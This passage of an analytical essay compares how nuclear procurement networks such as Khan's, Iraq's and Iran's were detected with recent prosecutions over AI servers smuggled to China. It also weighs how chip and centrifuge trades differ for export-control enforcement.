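Libya had ordered roughly a million parts, and the best-known seizure in the history of nuclear smuggling caught about 2.5 per cent of them. Albright and Hinderstein report that the SCOPE factory was to make 15 per cent of the components. If so, the seized boxes held about a sixth of SCOPE's share.

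The Malaysian specialists who could not identify these parts had seen only photographs, and their government had reasons to welcome their finding. The prime minister, Abdullah Ahmad Badawi, had called the parts "generic" two weeks before the police published that finding, and his son was the biggest shareholder in SCOPE's parent company. But he had also told the police to investigate "without fear or favour", according to AFP's *PM vows 'no favours' probe into son's alleged Libyan nuclear link* (2004).

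The specialists were probably still right. The searchers at Taranto knew what they had found because intelligence had told them what to look for. Without a tip, a customs officer might at most have wondered about the quantities, since three of the nine types came in exactly the same number, as they would if each machine used one of each type.

Tahir told the Malaysian police that the *BBC China* was also carrying castings and electrical machinery from a Turkish supplier, and that these still reached Libya. He said that two weeks after the seizure he sent electrical equipment from another Turkish supplier through Dubai, and that it arrived without trouble. The police found this suspicious and said the action against the ship deserved scepticism.

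Tahir had reasons to embarrass the Americans, but Albright and Hinderstein confirm the main point, writing that the ship held many Turkish-made centrifuge parts that nobody intercepted and that Libya later handed over. Incomplete intelligence explains this better than a plot does. If the CIA's information came from Urs Tinner, it would have covered the factory where he worked much better than the workshops in Turkey.

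Officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that the seizure may have helped persuade Libya to give up its weapons programme, which it did on 19 December. One said that the Libyans "saw how much we knew about what they were doing". But Libya had already been negotiating in secret for months, and Corera calls its decision a lucky break for governments that were unsure how to stop Khan. Libya then handed over centrifuges, a weapon design and documents that exposed much of the network, revealing far more than the seizure had.

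The State Department publicly confirmed the seizure at the end of December. Albright and Hinderstein think this may have been too early, because some members of the network realised they had been discovered and are suspected of destroying evidence. Malaysian police had started their own investigation only in November, after the CIA and MI6 visited them, and by then Tinner and his hard disk were gone.

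### Inspectors in Iraq

Before the Gulf War, IAEA inspectors visited Iraq about twice a year and found nothing wrong. They could check only the nuclear material that Iraq had declared. Iraq did some of its secret research at Tuwaitha, the site the inspectors were visiting, in buildings they had no right to enter.

The ceasefire terms of April 1991 let inspectors go almost anywhere in Iraq. In late June a team arrived at a military site near Fallujah as lorries were leaving with large pieces of equipment. The inspectors followed and photographed the lorries while Iraqi soldiers fired over their heads. The equipment came from electromagnetic separators, which enrich uranium, and in July Iraq admitted that it had been working on this method as well as on centrifuges.

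An electromagnetic separator turns uranium into a beam of charged particles and bends the beam with a powerful magnet. The lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply, so a separate collector can catch it. The United States used the method to enrich uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and soon dropped it because it was inefficient. Few analysts expected anyone to use it again.

Monitoring Iraq's purchases did not reveal the electromagnetic programme. American reports describing the technology had been public for decades, and Iraq could make much of the equipment in its own factories. Its foreign purchases, such as large iron pieces for magnets, looked like orders for ordinary heavy engineering, and most were not on control lists. American officials learned about the programme from an Iraqi defector after the war, and satellite photographs helped inspectors find the equipment. People looking for suspicious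 orders tend to look for those they would place themselves, but Iraq had chosen a method that Western engineers considered obsolete.

The inspectors' next important find came in September 1991, when they seized documents in Baghdad about the design of a bomb. Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a car park for four days before letting them leave with the papers.

Even this did not reveal everything. In August 1995 Hussein Kamel, who had run Iraq's military industry, fled to Jordan. Iraq expected him to talk, so it took UN inspectors to his farm and gave them boxes containing more than half a million pages, claiming that he had hidden the documents from the government. Iraq also admitted that after invading Kuwait it had started a crash programme to extract enriched uranium from its safeguarded reactor fuel and make one bomb by the spring of 1991.

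The new material included the memo about Khan's offer and much more about the centrifuge programme and its German helpers. By then inspectors had been in Iraq for four years, with wider powers than the IAEA had ever had anywhere. They had found and destroyed most of the important equipment, but they had learned much less about who supplied it.

### Natanz and the uranium traces

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exile group, revealed a secret nuclear site at Natanz at a press conference in Washington. Several journalists have since reported that the group got its information from Israeli intelligence. If so, at least one government already knew about Natanz and preferred to let someone else announce it.

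Inspectors first entered the site, which Iran had claimed was for desertification research, in February 2003. Corera writes that they walked past a single centrifuge in a glass box, then saw a hall with a group of working machines and a much larger hall with room for about 50,000. Olli Heinonen, who had worked on Iran for years, was stunned that the programme had got so far. He asked his escort how Iran had done it, and the man said the information came from the internet.

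A British inspector, Trevor Edwards, however, recognised the centrifuges. They matched, to the millimetre, the ones he remembered from working at Urenco in the 1970s. Edwards was looking at whole machines, while the Malaysian specialists had only photographs of loose parts.

IAEA inspectors also wiped surfaces with small cloths, and laboratories examined the dust for microscopic particles of uranium. The mix of isotopes in a particle shows how enriched it is. In 2003 the laboratories found highly enriched particles in samples from Natanz, although Iran said it had not enriched any uranium. They found more in samples from Kalaye Electric's workshop in Tehran, which Iran had renovated during the months when it refused to allow sampling there.

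Iran explained that the particles had arrived on imported parts, which meant dropping its earlier claim that it had developed the centrifuges without foreign help. In September 2003, the IAEA's governing board then asked all countries to assist with the investigation, a request that Albright and Hinderstein call diplomatic code for Pakistan. Pakistan sent centrifuge parts to Vienna for comparison in 2005, and the results on balance supported Iran's account of most of the particles. The particles had linked the machines to Pakistan years after the sale, and had largely cleared Iran of the suspicion that it had made highly enriched uranium itself.

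Western agencies had been reading telexes from the Physics Research Center about ten years earlier. They knew who some of the buyers were and what those buyers were asking for, but could not tell from this how quickly Iran was turning its purchases into a working plant.

### How long each operation stayed hidden

Khan appears twice in the table because he first bought for Pakistan and later sold to others. The lag is the time between the first known deal and public exposure.

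| Operation | First known deal | First official suspicion | Public exposure | Lag in years | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan, buying for Pakistan | About 1976 | 1975 | July 1978 | About 2 | Questions in the British Parliament about inverters |
| Khan, selling abroad | 1987 | Early 1990s | December 2003 to February 2004 | About 16 | Informants, the *BBC China* and Libya's decision to give up its programme |
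| Iraq | 1987 | September 1988 | Mid-1991 | About 4 | Inspections after the Gulf War |
| Iran | 1987 | Early 1990s | August 2002 | About 15 | An exile group, then inspections and sampling |

Iraq's four years would have been longer if it had not invaded Kuwait. The embargo, the war and the inspections all followed from the invasion, not from anyone noticing a centrifuge order. The date of first suspicion is also on the early side, because Kowalsky's tip in 1988 concerned parts for a bomb's trigger. The first known official warning about Iraqi purchases for enrichment came from the State Department in February 1990.

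Governments had suspicions about Iran and Khan's sales within about five years, and most of the delay came afterwards. Some of that delay was a choice. The CIA's *Improving Role of Intel* says policymakers concluded, rightly or wrongly, that they had no strong way to stop Pakistan once its programme was fully under way. It adds that intelligence agencies were reluctant to press the facts on policymakers, which made the evidence easier to ignore.

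These dates of first suspicion may be unreliable, though, because they come from memoirs, leaks and later investigations by people who already knew the outcome. A hint that looks clear in hindsight may have been one of hundreds at the time, most of which led nowhere.

Libya's purchases stayed hidden for only about six years, from 1997 to 2003. Libya had placed by far the largest order, and Corera thinks the network's growth led to its downfall. More workshops and middlemen meant more people who could talk. But Western agencies were also watching Khan more closely by then, and Libya eventually announced its programme itself. One case isn't enough to separate these explanations.

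### The operations missing from the record

The table includes only operations that grew large and later became public. When a supplier turns down an inquiry, or a licensing office refuses an application and the buyer gives up, hardly anyone hears about it. Governments also have reasons to keep their successes quiet. After the *BBC China* seizure became news, a State Department official argued that secrecy about such seizures protects investigations. The public record of nuclear smuggling therefore consists mostly of cases in which controls failed for years, and it probably makes the controls look worse than they were.

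The table is also biased in the other direction because it omits operations that nobody has discovered. The unidentified customer whom Khan's associates discussed may be one example. Albright and Hinderstein also thought workshops might have made enrichment parts for buyers who remain unknown. Nobody knows how many attempts failed early or how many succeeded unseen, so the average lag in the table would be a poor guide to a typical operation.

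The surviving evidence is uneven as well. Inspectors could read Iraq's files because it had lost a war, and Libya's because it had decided to cooperate. Pakistan and Iran kept most of theirs secret, so outsiders probably know least about the methods that worked for the more successful buyers.

Studies of intelligence estimates help with part of this problem because they also count correct estimates and false alarms. The political scientists Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount published one such study of American estimates in 2014. A similarly titled conference paper, *Misunderestimation* (2006), describes how the United States overestimated the progress of some countries and underestimated that of others.

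Montgomery sees overestimates as the more persistent problem. According to Koch in *Weapons grade*, he places the missing Iraqi weapons of 2003 in a pattern that goes back decades. The Wilson Center's *Alexander H. Montgomery* gives part of his reasoning, which is that every country, even those with elaborate smuggling networks, has taken longer to build a bomb than the United States did in the Second World War, because nuclear knowledge and equipment are hard to transfer. Iraq's large orders for steel and motor parts could have led an analyst to overestimate its progress in the same way.

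A researcher who compared American, British and German estimates, however, wrote in Good Authority that underestimates were more typical. *Separating isotope facts from fallacies*, which covers American, British and West German assessments of India and Argentina, finds that agencies did not habitually exaggerate unless they expected an arms race, and that more information about a country's intentions did not necessarily make their estimates more accurate. In 1969, for example, British intelligence promised ministers six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test in the atmosphere, though it added that India could probably conceal preparations for a simple demonstration. India's 1974 explosion came without warning.

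The most encouraging result comes from *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2022), which examined close to 200 American assessments from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80 per cent of those Miller could test were correct. Accuracy rose from very low in the late 1950s to very high in the 1960s, which he attributes to learning from early failures. But these assessments were about whether governments wanted the bomb, and were made before Khan began buying parts. An agency can be right about what a government wants and still miss most of what it buys, as happened with Iraq in the late 1980s.

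Agencies can also overcorrect after one failure. American analysts missed Iraq's electromagnetic programme before 1991. They then had good reason to assume that Iraq was hiding more than they could see, but in 2003 that assumption was wrong.

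## How controlled AI servers have reached China

Until November 2026, an American company could usually send AI servers to Malaysia or Singapore without a licence, so smugglers did not have to deceive a licensing officer. They needed a seller who believed, or was willing to pretend, that the servers would stay in Southeast Asia, and a freight company to send them on to China.

Prosecutors in the United States and Taiwan have described schemes of this kind that range from a few hundred chips to servers worth hundreds of millions of dollars. At least three defendants have pleaded guilty. Most of the other claims are still allegations, and some of the evidence may not hold up in court. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* counted 14 defendants in five American cases in December 2026 and reported that a court had already excluded key evidence in one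 of them.

### Two small fronts

Janford Realtor, a company in Tampa, Florida, never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that, starting in September 2023, its two owners and two other people conspired to buy Nvidia chips through the company and send them to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two shipments between October 2024 and January 2025 contained about 400 A100s, according to Fox Business' *2 Americans, 2 Chinese nationals accused of illegally exporting Nvidia GPUs*. The group received more than $3.8 million from China.

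A seller who looked up Janford would have had reason to wonder why a property company wanted AI chips. TDG, Iraq's front in London, at least looked like a trading house. But 400 chips fill only about 50 servers, and an order that small may not have prompted questions. It is unclear what drew investigators to the group, but they evidently knew about it before the arrests in November 2025, because they stopped two later shipments, one with ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers containing H100s and the other with 50 H200s.

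ALX Solutions opened in El Monte, California, shortly after the first chip controls of October 2022. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Chinese Nationals Arrested on Complaint Alleging they Illegally Shipped to China*, the company sent at least 21 shipments to shipping and freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia. Such companies are unusual buyers of AI chips because their business is moving other people's goods. None of them paid ALX, which instead received money from Hong Kong and China, including $1 million from one Chinese company in January 2024.

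In 2023 ALX gave Supermicro an invoice for more than $28.4 million that named a customer in Singapore. Coinlive's *US Cracks Down On Illegal AI Chip Exports* reports that an American official later found no such company at the stated address. A visit before the sale could have revealed this.

The complaint against ALX's founders rests largely on export records, business records and company websites, which investigators compared with the payments. Agents then searched the company's office in the summer of 2025 and found messages on two founders' phones about sending chips through Malaysia to evade US law.

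In January 2026 a Chinese national living in Southern California pleaded guilty in Los Angeles to conspiring to export AI chips worth "tens of millions of dollars", according to Clough's *Calif. Resident Pleads Guilty To Shipping AI Chips To China* (2026). The place and amount fit ALX. Clough's *Chinese National Gets 1 Year In AI Chip Export Scheme* (2026) reports a sentence of one year and one day that June, probably for the same person. By comparison, Sihai Cheng had received nine years for selling Iran pressure transducers worth $1.8 million, though the judge found that he had supported a nuclear weapons programme.

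### Resellers

Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful exports. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* describes the wider investigation, Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. The US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, said Hao Global had "virtually no assets or resources", according to KEDT (2025). The company paid for the chips with more than $50 million from China, some of it from a logistics company in Hong Kong.

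Two other men have pleaded not guilty to related charges, according to The Wire China. Prosecutors allege that associates of one of them, Fanyue Gong, obtained chips through straw buyers, who buy in their own names for someone else. The sellers were told that the chips were for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. A sale within the United States requires no export papers, so a seller who believed the story had little reason to think about export law.

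Workers in American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with those of SANDKYAN, a nonexistent company. The shipping papers described the chips as generic computer parts. The other man, Benlin Yuan, ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Prosecutors say he helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled chips for the Hong Kong logistics company, and later discussed what story to tell officials to get detained goods released.

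Officials found this network much faster than they found ALX. They arrested Hsu in May 2025, according to KEDT, about seven months after the first exports. The Justice Department's announcement does not explain what led them to him. The false labels may have helped the chips pass a casual look, but once officers opened a box, the labels were evidence of fraud. SCOPE's casings were shipped under the factory's real logo.

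The Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper on 8 December 2025, the same day President Trump allowed sales of the H200 to China. Many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

The largest reseller case became public in October 2026. Agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of Earthmade Computer, a technology company near Los Angeles, on charges of smuggling more than $300 million in servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). Prosecutors allege that Lui gave American manufacturers false papers naming users in Malaysia and Singapore.

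One order was for 27 servers with H100s, for about $7.6 million. At that price, $300 million would buy roughly 1,070 servers, or about 8,500 chips. A packing list showed the 27 servers going to Kuala Lumpur. Soon afterwards, an alleged co-conspirator told a Malaysian government official by email that all of them had gone on to China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* (2026). The sender may have seen little risk in admitting this, because sending the servers on to China broke American law but not necessarily Malaysian law. Malaysian police had similarly said that SCOPE's exports to Dubai broke no law in Malaysia.

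Earthmade's payments also looked less suspicious than ALX's. In 2024 Earthmade received more than $176 million from two shipping companies in Malaysia, so a bank would have seen the money coming from the country where the goods were supposedly going. The bank might still have asked why shipping companies were paying for servers.

It is not clear how investigators found Earthmade. NDTV Profit's *Man Charged With Illegally Shipping Nvidia Chips To China* quotes Nvidia saying its work with law enforcement "has led to prosecutions", but the quote doesn't establish whether Nvidia helped with this one. Prosecutors date the shipments to 2023 and 2024, so the arrest came about two years after the last one.

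Another group seems to have failed to get the servers it wanted. The U.S. Department of Justice alleges that two Americans and a Chinese national began conspiring in May 2023 to buy servers from a California company and send them to China through Thailand. Prosecutors charged the three in spring 2026, almost three years later. The Americans appear to have been executives of IT resellers, according to CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. Nvidia told CRN that the group had made several attempts, failed its checks and "did not receive GPUs from us". Nvidia sells most of its chips through other companies, so the group could still have got some elsewhere. If the attempt did fail, cases like it hardly ever appear in the nuclear record.

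### Insiders at Supermicro and Nvidia

In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with Supermicro: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder, board member and senior vice-president; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside broker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* sets out the allegations without naming Supermicro, which is not a defendant.

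Liaw and Chang allegedly told executives of a company in Southeast Asia to order servers as if for its own use. Between 2024 and 2025, the company bought about $2.5 billion worth. Supermicro assembled many of the servers in the United States and shipped them through Taiwan to the buyer. A logistics firm then repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The share that went to China is not public, but prosecutors say at least $510 million worth were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025 alone.

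The AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May, probably influenced the timing of those shipments. Liaw had urged an executive at the buying company to move orders "before May 13!", according to messages that Fortune (2026) quotes from the indictment. A surge in exports before a new control takes effect gives officials some reason to check who is buying, although honest customers also rush to get their orders in.

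News of other arrests worried the people involved but did not stop them. In March 2025 the executive sent Liaw an article about accused smugglers and wrote that he was "very concerned". That August a broker sent Liaw a Justice Department press release about further arrests, possibly those at ALX. Liaw replied with a row of sobbing-face emojis and, prosecutors say, carried on.

Supermicro's compliance team audited the buyer that same month and recorded 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors allege that the auditors saw non-working replicas in the right casings, and that the real servers were already in China. The group made thousands of them. When the Commerce Department planned its own inspection in December, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to loosen serial-number stickers and move them onto the replicas. Sun then answered the officials' questions while posing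 as an assistant from the buyer's law firm.

Surveillance cameras had recorded the work with the stickers, and prosecutors published the pictures. Neither the prosecutors nor the company has explained what first raised suspicion. The auditors had checked that objects with the right shape and labels were in the warehouse. If they had asked to see a few of the servers running, the replicas would have failed at once.

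Cheng had removed the serial numbers from his transducers to hide where they came from, whereas in the Supermicro case the serial numbers were allegedly left behind so that the servers would appear not to have moved.

Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. EconoTimes reports that his plea agreement, dated 12 November 2026, requires him to give information and testimony if prosecutors ask, and that his sentencing is set for September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang remains at large. Supermicro has cut its ties with all three men.

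In Taiwan, the Keelung District Prosecutors' Office charged nine people, including Supermicro employees, on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers built around Nvidia's B300 chip. China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026) reports that the office described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the "central figure", and that this was the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports. Prosecutors allege that 74 of the servers reached China.

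Supermicro says its cooperation with the Taiwanese authorities led them to seize 50 servers that buyers had obtained by deception from an authorised reseller. ServerNews' *Подрядчик Supermicro Тин-Вэй Сунь признался в контрабанде серверов с ИИ-чипами NVIDIA* reports this claim and the detention of four people who worked for the company. If these 50 servers belonged to the same order, investigators have accounted for all but six. The date of the first shipment is not public, but Nvidia announced the B300 only in March 2025, so the charges must have come less than a year and a half after that shipment.

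### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, has bought Nvidia chips for data centres in Southeast Asia and rents out computing power there. According to press reports, it imported at least 136,000 chips, while Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference of 50,000 would fill more than 6,000 eight-chip servers, about three times the number in the Supermicro audit.

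The missing 50,000 chips may have been in storage, where chips can sit for months before a data centre is ready for them. Nvidia may also have counted before some arrived, or missed some sites. Megaspeed has denied breaking export rules, and Nvidia has said that it found no reason during its visits to think that chips had been diverted. The *New York Times* reported in October 2025 that the US Commerce Department was investigating Megaspeed, and police in Singapore confirmed an inquiry too. Megaspeed is not a defendant in any of the prosecutions described above.

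Megaspeed could also rent computing power to Chinese customers without sending any chips to China, which was generally legal at the time. This weakens the suspicion of smuggling, which would have put a large legal business at risk. But a genuine data centre would also be far better cover than a rented warehouse full of replicas. An inspector would find working servers, and could discover a diversion only by counting them all and comparing the total with the import records.

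### How long the schemes ran

| Case | First alleged exports | First arrests or charges | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALX Solutions | October 2022 | August 2025 | 34 months |
| Earthmade | 2023 | October 2026 | About 3 years |
| Supermicro | Late 2023 or 2024 | March 2026 | About 2 years |
| Janford Realtor | October 2024 | November 2025 | 13 months |
| Operation Gatekeeper | October 2024 | May 2025 | 7 months |

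These gaps are short compared with the 15 or 16 years for Iran and for Khan's sales abroad. But the chip controls began only in October 2022, so no scheme that investigators had found by the end of 2026 could have lasted much more than four years. A scheme that began in 2022 and stayed hidden as long as Khan's sales did would not be found until the late 2030s.

Officials appear to have seized a larger share of the goods in two chip cases than in the best-known nuclear seizure, that of the *BBC China*. In Operation Gatekeeper, they seized more than $50 million worth of chips, against exports and attempted exports of at least $160 million. In Taiwan, they may have recovered 50 of 130 servers. The boxes taken off the *BBC China* held about 2.5 per cent of the parts Libya had ordered. Investigators in the two chip cases arrived while goods were still moving, which they rarely managed with nuclear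 equipment. In the Supermicro case, however, the indictment describes servers that had already gone.

Informants provided many of the breakthroughs against the nuclear networks. Payment records, shipping papers and phone messages appear more often in the chip cases, perhaps because prosecutors prefer to cite evidence that does not expose a source. Several of these defendants also wrote plainly about what they were doing, as Cheng had, and so left more evidence than a more careful group would have.

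### Methods the two trades share

| Technique | Nuclear purchases | AI servers |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | TDG in London, buying for Iraq | Janford Realtor in Florida (alleged); Hao Global in Texas (guilty plea) |
| Third country | Dubai, for parts going to Libya and Iran | Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand (mostly alleged) |
| False end user | Sharif University, for Iran's Physics Research Center | The Southeast Asian company in the Supermicro case (alleged) |
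| Insider | Sales staff at MKS Shanghai | A Supermicro co-founder and a manager in Taiwan; an Nvidia manager (all alleged) |
| Staged inspection | False accounts shown to MKS auditors | Replica servers shown to Supermicro's auditors and Commerce officials (alleged; broker pleaded guilty to related charges) |

Most of the fronts for chips were cruder than Iraq's. Iraq's TDG was owned by another plausible company, whereas Janford was in the wrong line of business and ALX's customer in Singapore was not at its address. The owners of the chip fronts may have needed less cover. Iraq's buyers had to satisfy manufacturers of specialised machines, who wanted to discuss what the machines were for. An AI server is a standard product, so a seller can fill the order without discussing its use.

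Judging by the value of the goods, insiders did the most damage in both trades. Qiang Hu's group at MKS diverted more than $6.5 million worth of transducers. Liaw allegedly deceived his own company's compliance staff while sitting on its board, where he was better placed than Hu to get large orders approved. Matrix Churchill is a closer parallel to Liaw's case, because its directors also told the authorities a false story to keep a valuable customer.

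Inspectors found uranium particles at the Kalaye Electric workshop even after Iran had renovated it. A server leaves no comparable trace in a warehouse once it has been removed, so the inspector at a staged inspection has to test whatever is standing in its place.

### Who the chips were for

Iraq's and Iran's nuclear buyers worked for their governments. Khan also worked for Pakistan's government before he began selling abroad, at least partly for his own profit. The people charged with smuggling chips mostly appear to be traders attracted by a large profit margin, and the Justice Department said the Supermicro defendants had acted to "drive sales and generate revenues". In its announcements of the Supermicro, ALX and Operation Gatekeeper cases, the department did not allege that the Chinese government directed the purchases.

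Earthmade may be an exception. The Los Angeles Times reports that Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government, while NDTV Profit's account of the same charges mentions only buyers in China. Even if a government body bought the servers, it may have bought them from a smuggler as a private company would, without organising the scheme.

Private demand could explain most of the trade. Chinese AI companies want Nvidia's chips, and the alleged conspirators in the Gatekeeper case include employees of one such company. Beijing has also held back lawful imports of the H20 and the H200, which would be odd if it were secretly buying the same hardware. But it might want to protect Chinese chipmakers from competition while still obtaining Nvidia's chips for a few important projects.

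American prosecutors can search the phone of a reseller in California, but the final buyers are in China and are seldom named publicly. Inspectors eventually read Iraq's and Libya's files, but outside investigators have had no similar access to a Chinese buyer's files. The public evidence might look much the same if a state agency had placed some of these orders through a private trader.

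## How AI chips differ from centrifuge parts

The AI server smugglers used much the same methods as the nuclear buyers, but the goods are very different. Some differences make an illicit purchase easier to detect and others make it harder. The table compares an order like Libya's for 10,000 centrifuges with a secret purchase of 100,000 AI chips.

| Property | Centrifuge parts | AI chips | Detecting a chip purchase is |
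|---|---|---|---|
| Recognisability | Ambiguous metal parts | Finished servers with serial numbers | Easier |
| Makers | Many possible workshops | One dominant designer, a few manufacturers | Easier |
| Lawful trade | Small for specialised parts | Millions of chips a year | Harder |
| Quantity | About a million parts | 12,500 servers | Harder, except for the payments |
| Useful life | Often decades | A few years | More urgent |
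| Law at the destination | The buyer is usually the government | Resale is legal in China | Easier for journalists, harder for prosecutors |
| Domestic substitutes | Possible for many parts | Weaker Chinese chips | Harder as these improve |

### Recognising and tracing the goods

Unlike the Malaysian specialists who were shown SCOPE's parts, a customs officer who opens a crate of AI servers can tell what is in it. Each chip also has an identifier that an inspector could check with a simple plug-in scanner, according to CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), a working paper from an American think tank.

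Few customers have a lawful reason to order centrifuge rotors, so anyone who recognises one has grounds for suspicion. But any data centre in Malaysia might order a crate of AI servers, so an enforcement officer who finds one still has to establish whether the buyer will keep the servers rather than pass them on.

Khan's network could recruit a factory in Malaysia because many factories could have cut the same aluminium tubes, but no workshop can make an H100 to order. Almost every smuggled chip was made lawfully by one of a few companies, so CNAS recommended focusing on the point of sale.

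Having so few sources also makes random checks possible. Suppose the authorities kept a register of who owned every exported chip, and could ask owners to produce particular ones. If *N* chips are missing from a stock of *S*, each check has a chance of *N/S* of finding a missing one. The number of checks needed to find at least one with probability *p* is then

ln(1 − *p*) / ln(1 − *N/S*).

CNAS estimated the exported stock of controlled chips in 2023 at about a million. If 10,000 of these were missing, 229 checks would have a 90 per cent chance of finding that at least one was gone. This holds only if the register of chips is complete and owners cannot pass off replicas as real chips, as the Supermicro defendants allegedly did. Still, nobody could have drawn up such a register for the world's vacuum pumps and aluminium tubes.

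### Hiding a large order

Iran's inquiry for 100,000 ring magnets attracted attention by its size alone, but an order for 100,000 AI chips might not. Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents was about 3 per cent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, which implies a stock of about 22 million. Another 100,000 H100-equivalents would have increased it by less than half of one per cent.

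An order for AI chips would be much more conspicuous in a country with few data centres than in one with many. Grunewald and Aird ranked a country's existing demand for AI chips as the most important factor in how easily smugglers could buy chips there unnoticed, ahead of weak rule of law or friendly relations with China.

A chip buyer also needs far fewer suppliers than Libya did, because 100,000 chips fit in 12,500 servers, and the buyer can get each server complete from one seller. But the servers would cost about $3.5 billion at the price in the Earthmade case, while the CIA believed Khan had charged Libya $100 million. Banks and investigators therefore have a better chance of noticing the payments, and payment records were an important part of the case against ALX.

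Seizing part of a chip order sets the buyer back less than seizing part of a centrifuge order. Libya's other centrifuge parts were useless without rotors, but an AI server works without the rest of its shipment. A buyer who loses a tenth of the servers has roughly nine-tenths of the computing power left.

Researchers underestimated how large this trade could become. In October 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that if people linked to the Chinese state tried to smuggle advanced chips on a large scale, they could obtain about 5,500 in 2025, with a 95 per cent range of 150 to 200,000. They lowered their estimate partly because they felt that smuggling is generally harder in practice than it looks from a distance. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is 280,000 chips, about fifty times as many, though its range of 110,000 to 751,000 overlaps with theirs.

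### How quickly chips age

Centrifuges stay useful for a long time. Iran was still installing its version of Pakistan's first model in 2013, nearly two decades after it bought used ones. AI chips lose their value much faster, because the performance a dollar buys was doubling roughly every two years when CNAS wrote in 2023. If that rate continues, new chips will offer four times as much performance per dollar as a chip that has been hidden for four years.

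Inspectors reached Natanz about 16 years after Iran's first deal with Khan, and there was still a programme to negotiate over. If inspectors found a secret data centre 16 years after its owner bought the chips, the equipment would have finished its useful work long before. Authorities would need to detect the purchase within two or three years to prevent much of the chips' use.

Chips also have a short life, so a state that wants to keep up with its rivals has to buy again every few years, and each new purchase is another opportunity to catch it.

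### Legal resale and Chinese chips

Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so traders can advertise them. Epoch AI cites a July 2024 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and a *New York Times* report the following month that found almost 100 shops claiming to have the chips. Reporters could call these sellers to ask about prices and quantities, which would have been hard with Khan's suppliers. But local police have no reason to arrest a trader for a lawful sale, and American prosecutors cannot reach one who stays in China. A government agency that imported chips for its own use would not need to advertise.

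International law is also weaker for AI chips than for centrifuge parts. *Moving Beyond Pretense*, a 2014 book edited by Sokolski, notes that in 2004 the UN Security Council required every member state to adopt export controls on sensitive technology for weapons of mass destruction. No comparable obligation covers AI chips.

China also makes its own AI chips. In 2023 Grunewald and Aird expected them to remain one or more generations behind the best foreign designs for the next decade. According to Epoch AI, smuggled hardware could sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that many buyers did not consider Chinese chips an adequate substitute. Better Chinese chips would reduce demand for smuggled ones, but they would also make the remaining smuggling harder to detect, because a large new data centre in China would no longer be a sign that someone had bought foreign hardware.

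### Kemp's objection to supply controls

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at MIT and former State Department adviser, thinks governments rely too much on controlling nuclear supplies. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), he argues that nearly all states could now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help and without materials that export controls could cover. He concludes that governments should pay more attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

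In his chapter in Sokolski's book, Kemp reviews the history of centrifuge development in 20 countries and reports that 14 of them had no foreign assistance in developing centrifuges suitable for making weapons. Where the dates are known, it took an average of 25 months to get a basic design ready for mass production. The necessary technology has changed little since the 1960s, while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere.

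Kemp also doubts that anyone would notice such a programme. The Soviet Union opened its first centrifuge plant in 1957, and the United States learned of it only after the Soviet collapse 34 years later, despite an intense effort to follow the Soviet weapons programme. Libya exposed its programme partly by dealing with Khan, whom intelligence agencies were watching. Kemp thinks Khan also often slowed his customers down by selling them incomplete plans for a machine that was unusually hard to make.

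If Kemp is right, monitoring purchases mostly catches states that choose to buy abroad, and more capable states do not need to. The nuclear record would then be a poor guide to what a determined state could hide.

David Albright has long taken the opposite view. In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Concerns and Export Controls in Russia* (2002), he told a Senate subcommittee that proliferation "depends on illicit foreign assistance." He and Hinderstein thought that Khan's designs and sample machines had let Iran skip many difficult steps. In *A Case Study of Illicit Transfer of Nuclear and Nuclear-Related Technology* (2023), Albright stressed that technical data and assistance are critical both for using controlled goods and for learning to produce them at home. On this view, even a state that makes its own centrifuges may first have needed foreign help to learn how.

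Kemp's independent programmes include those of West Germany, France, Japan, Sweden and Australia. It is less clear that a poorer country with fewer engineers could do the same. His figure of 25 months also excludes the time needed to build and start up a plant. Even with German help, Iraq had tested only single machines after more than three years.

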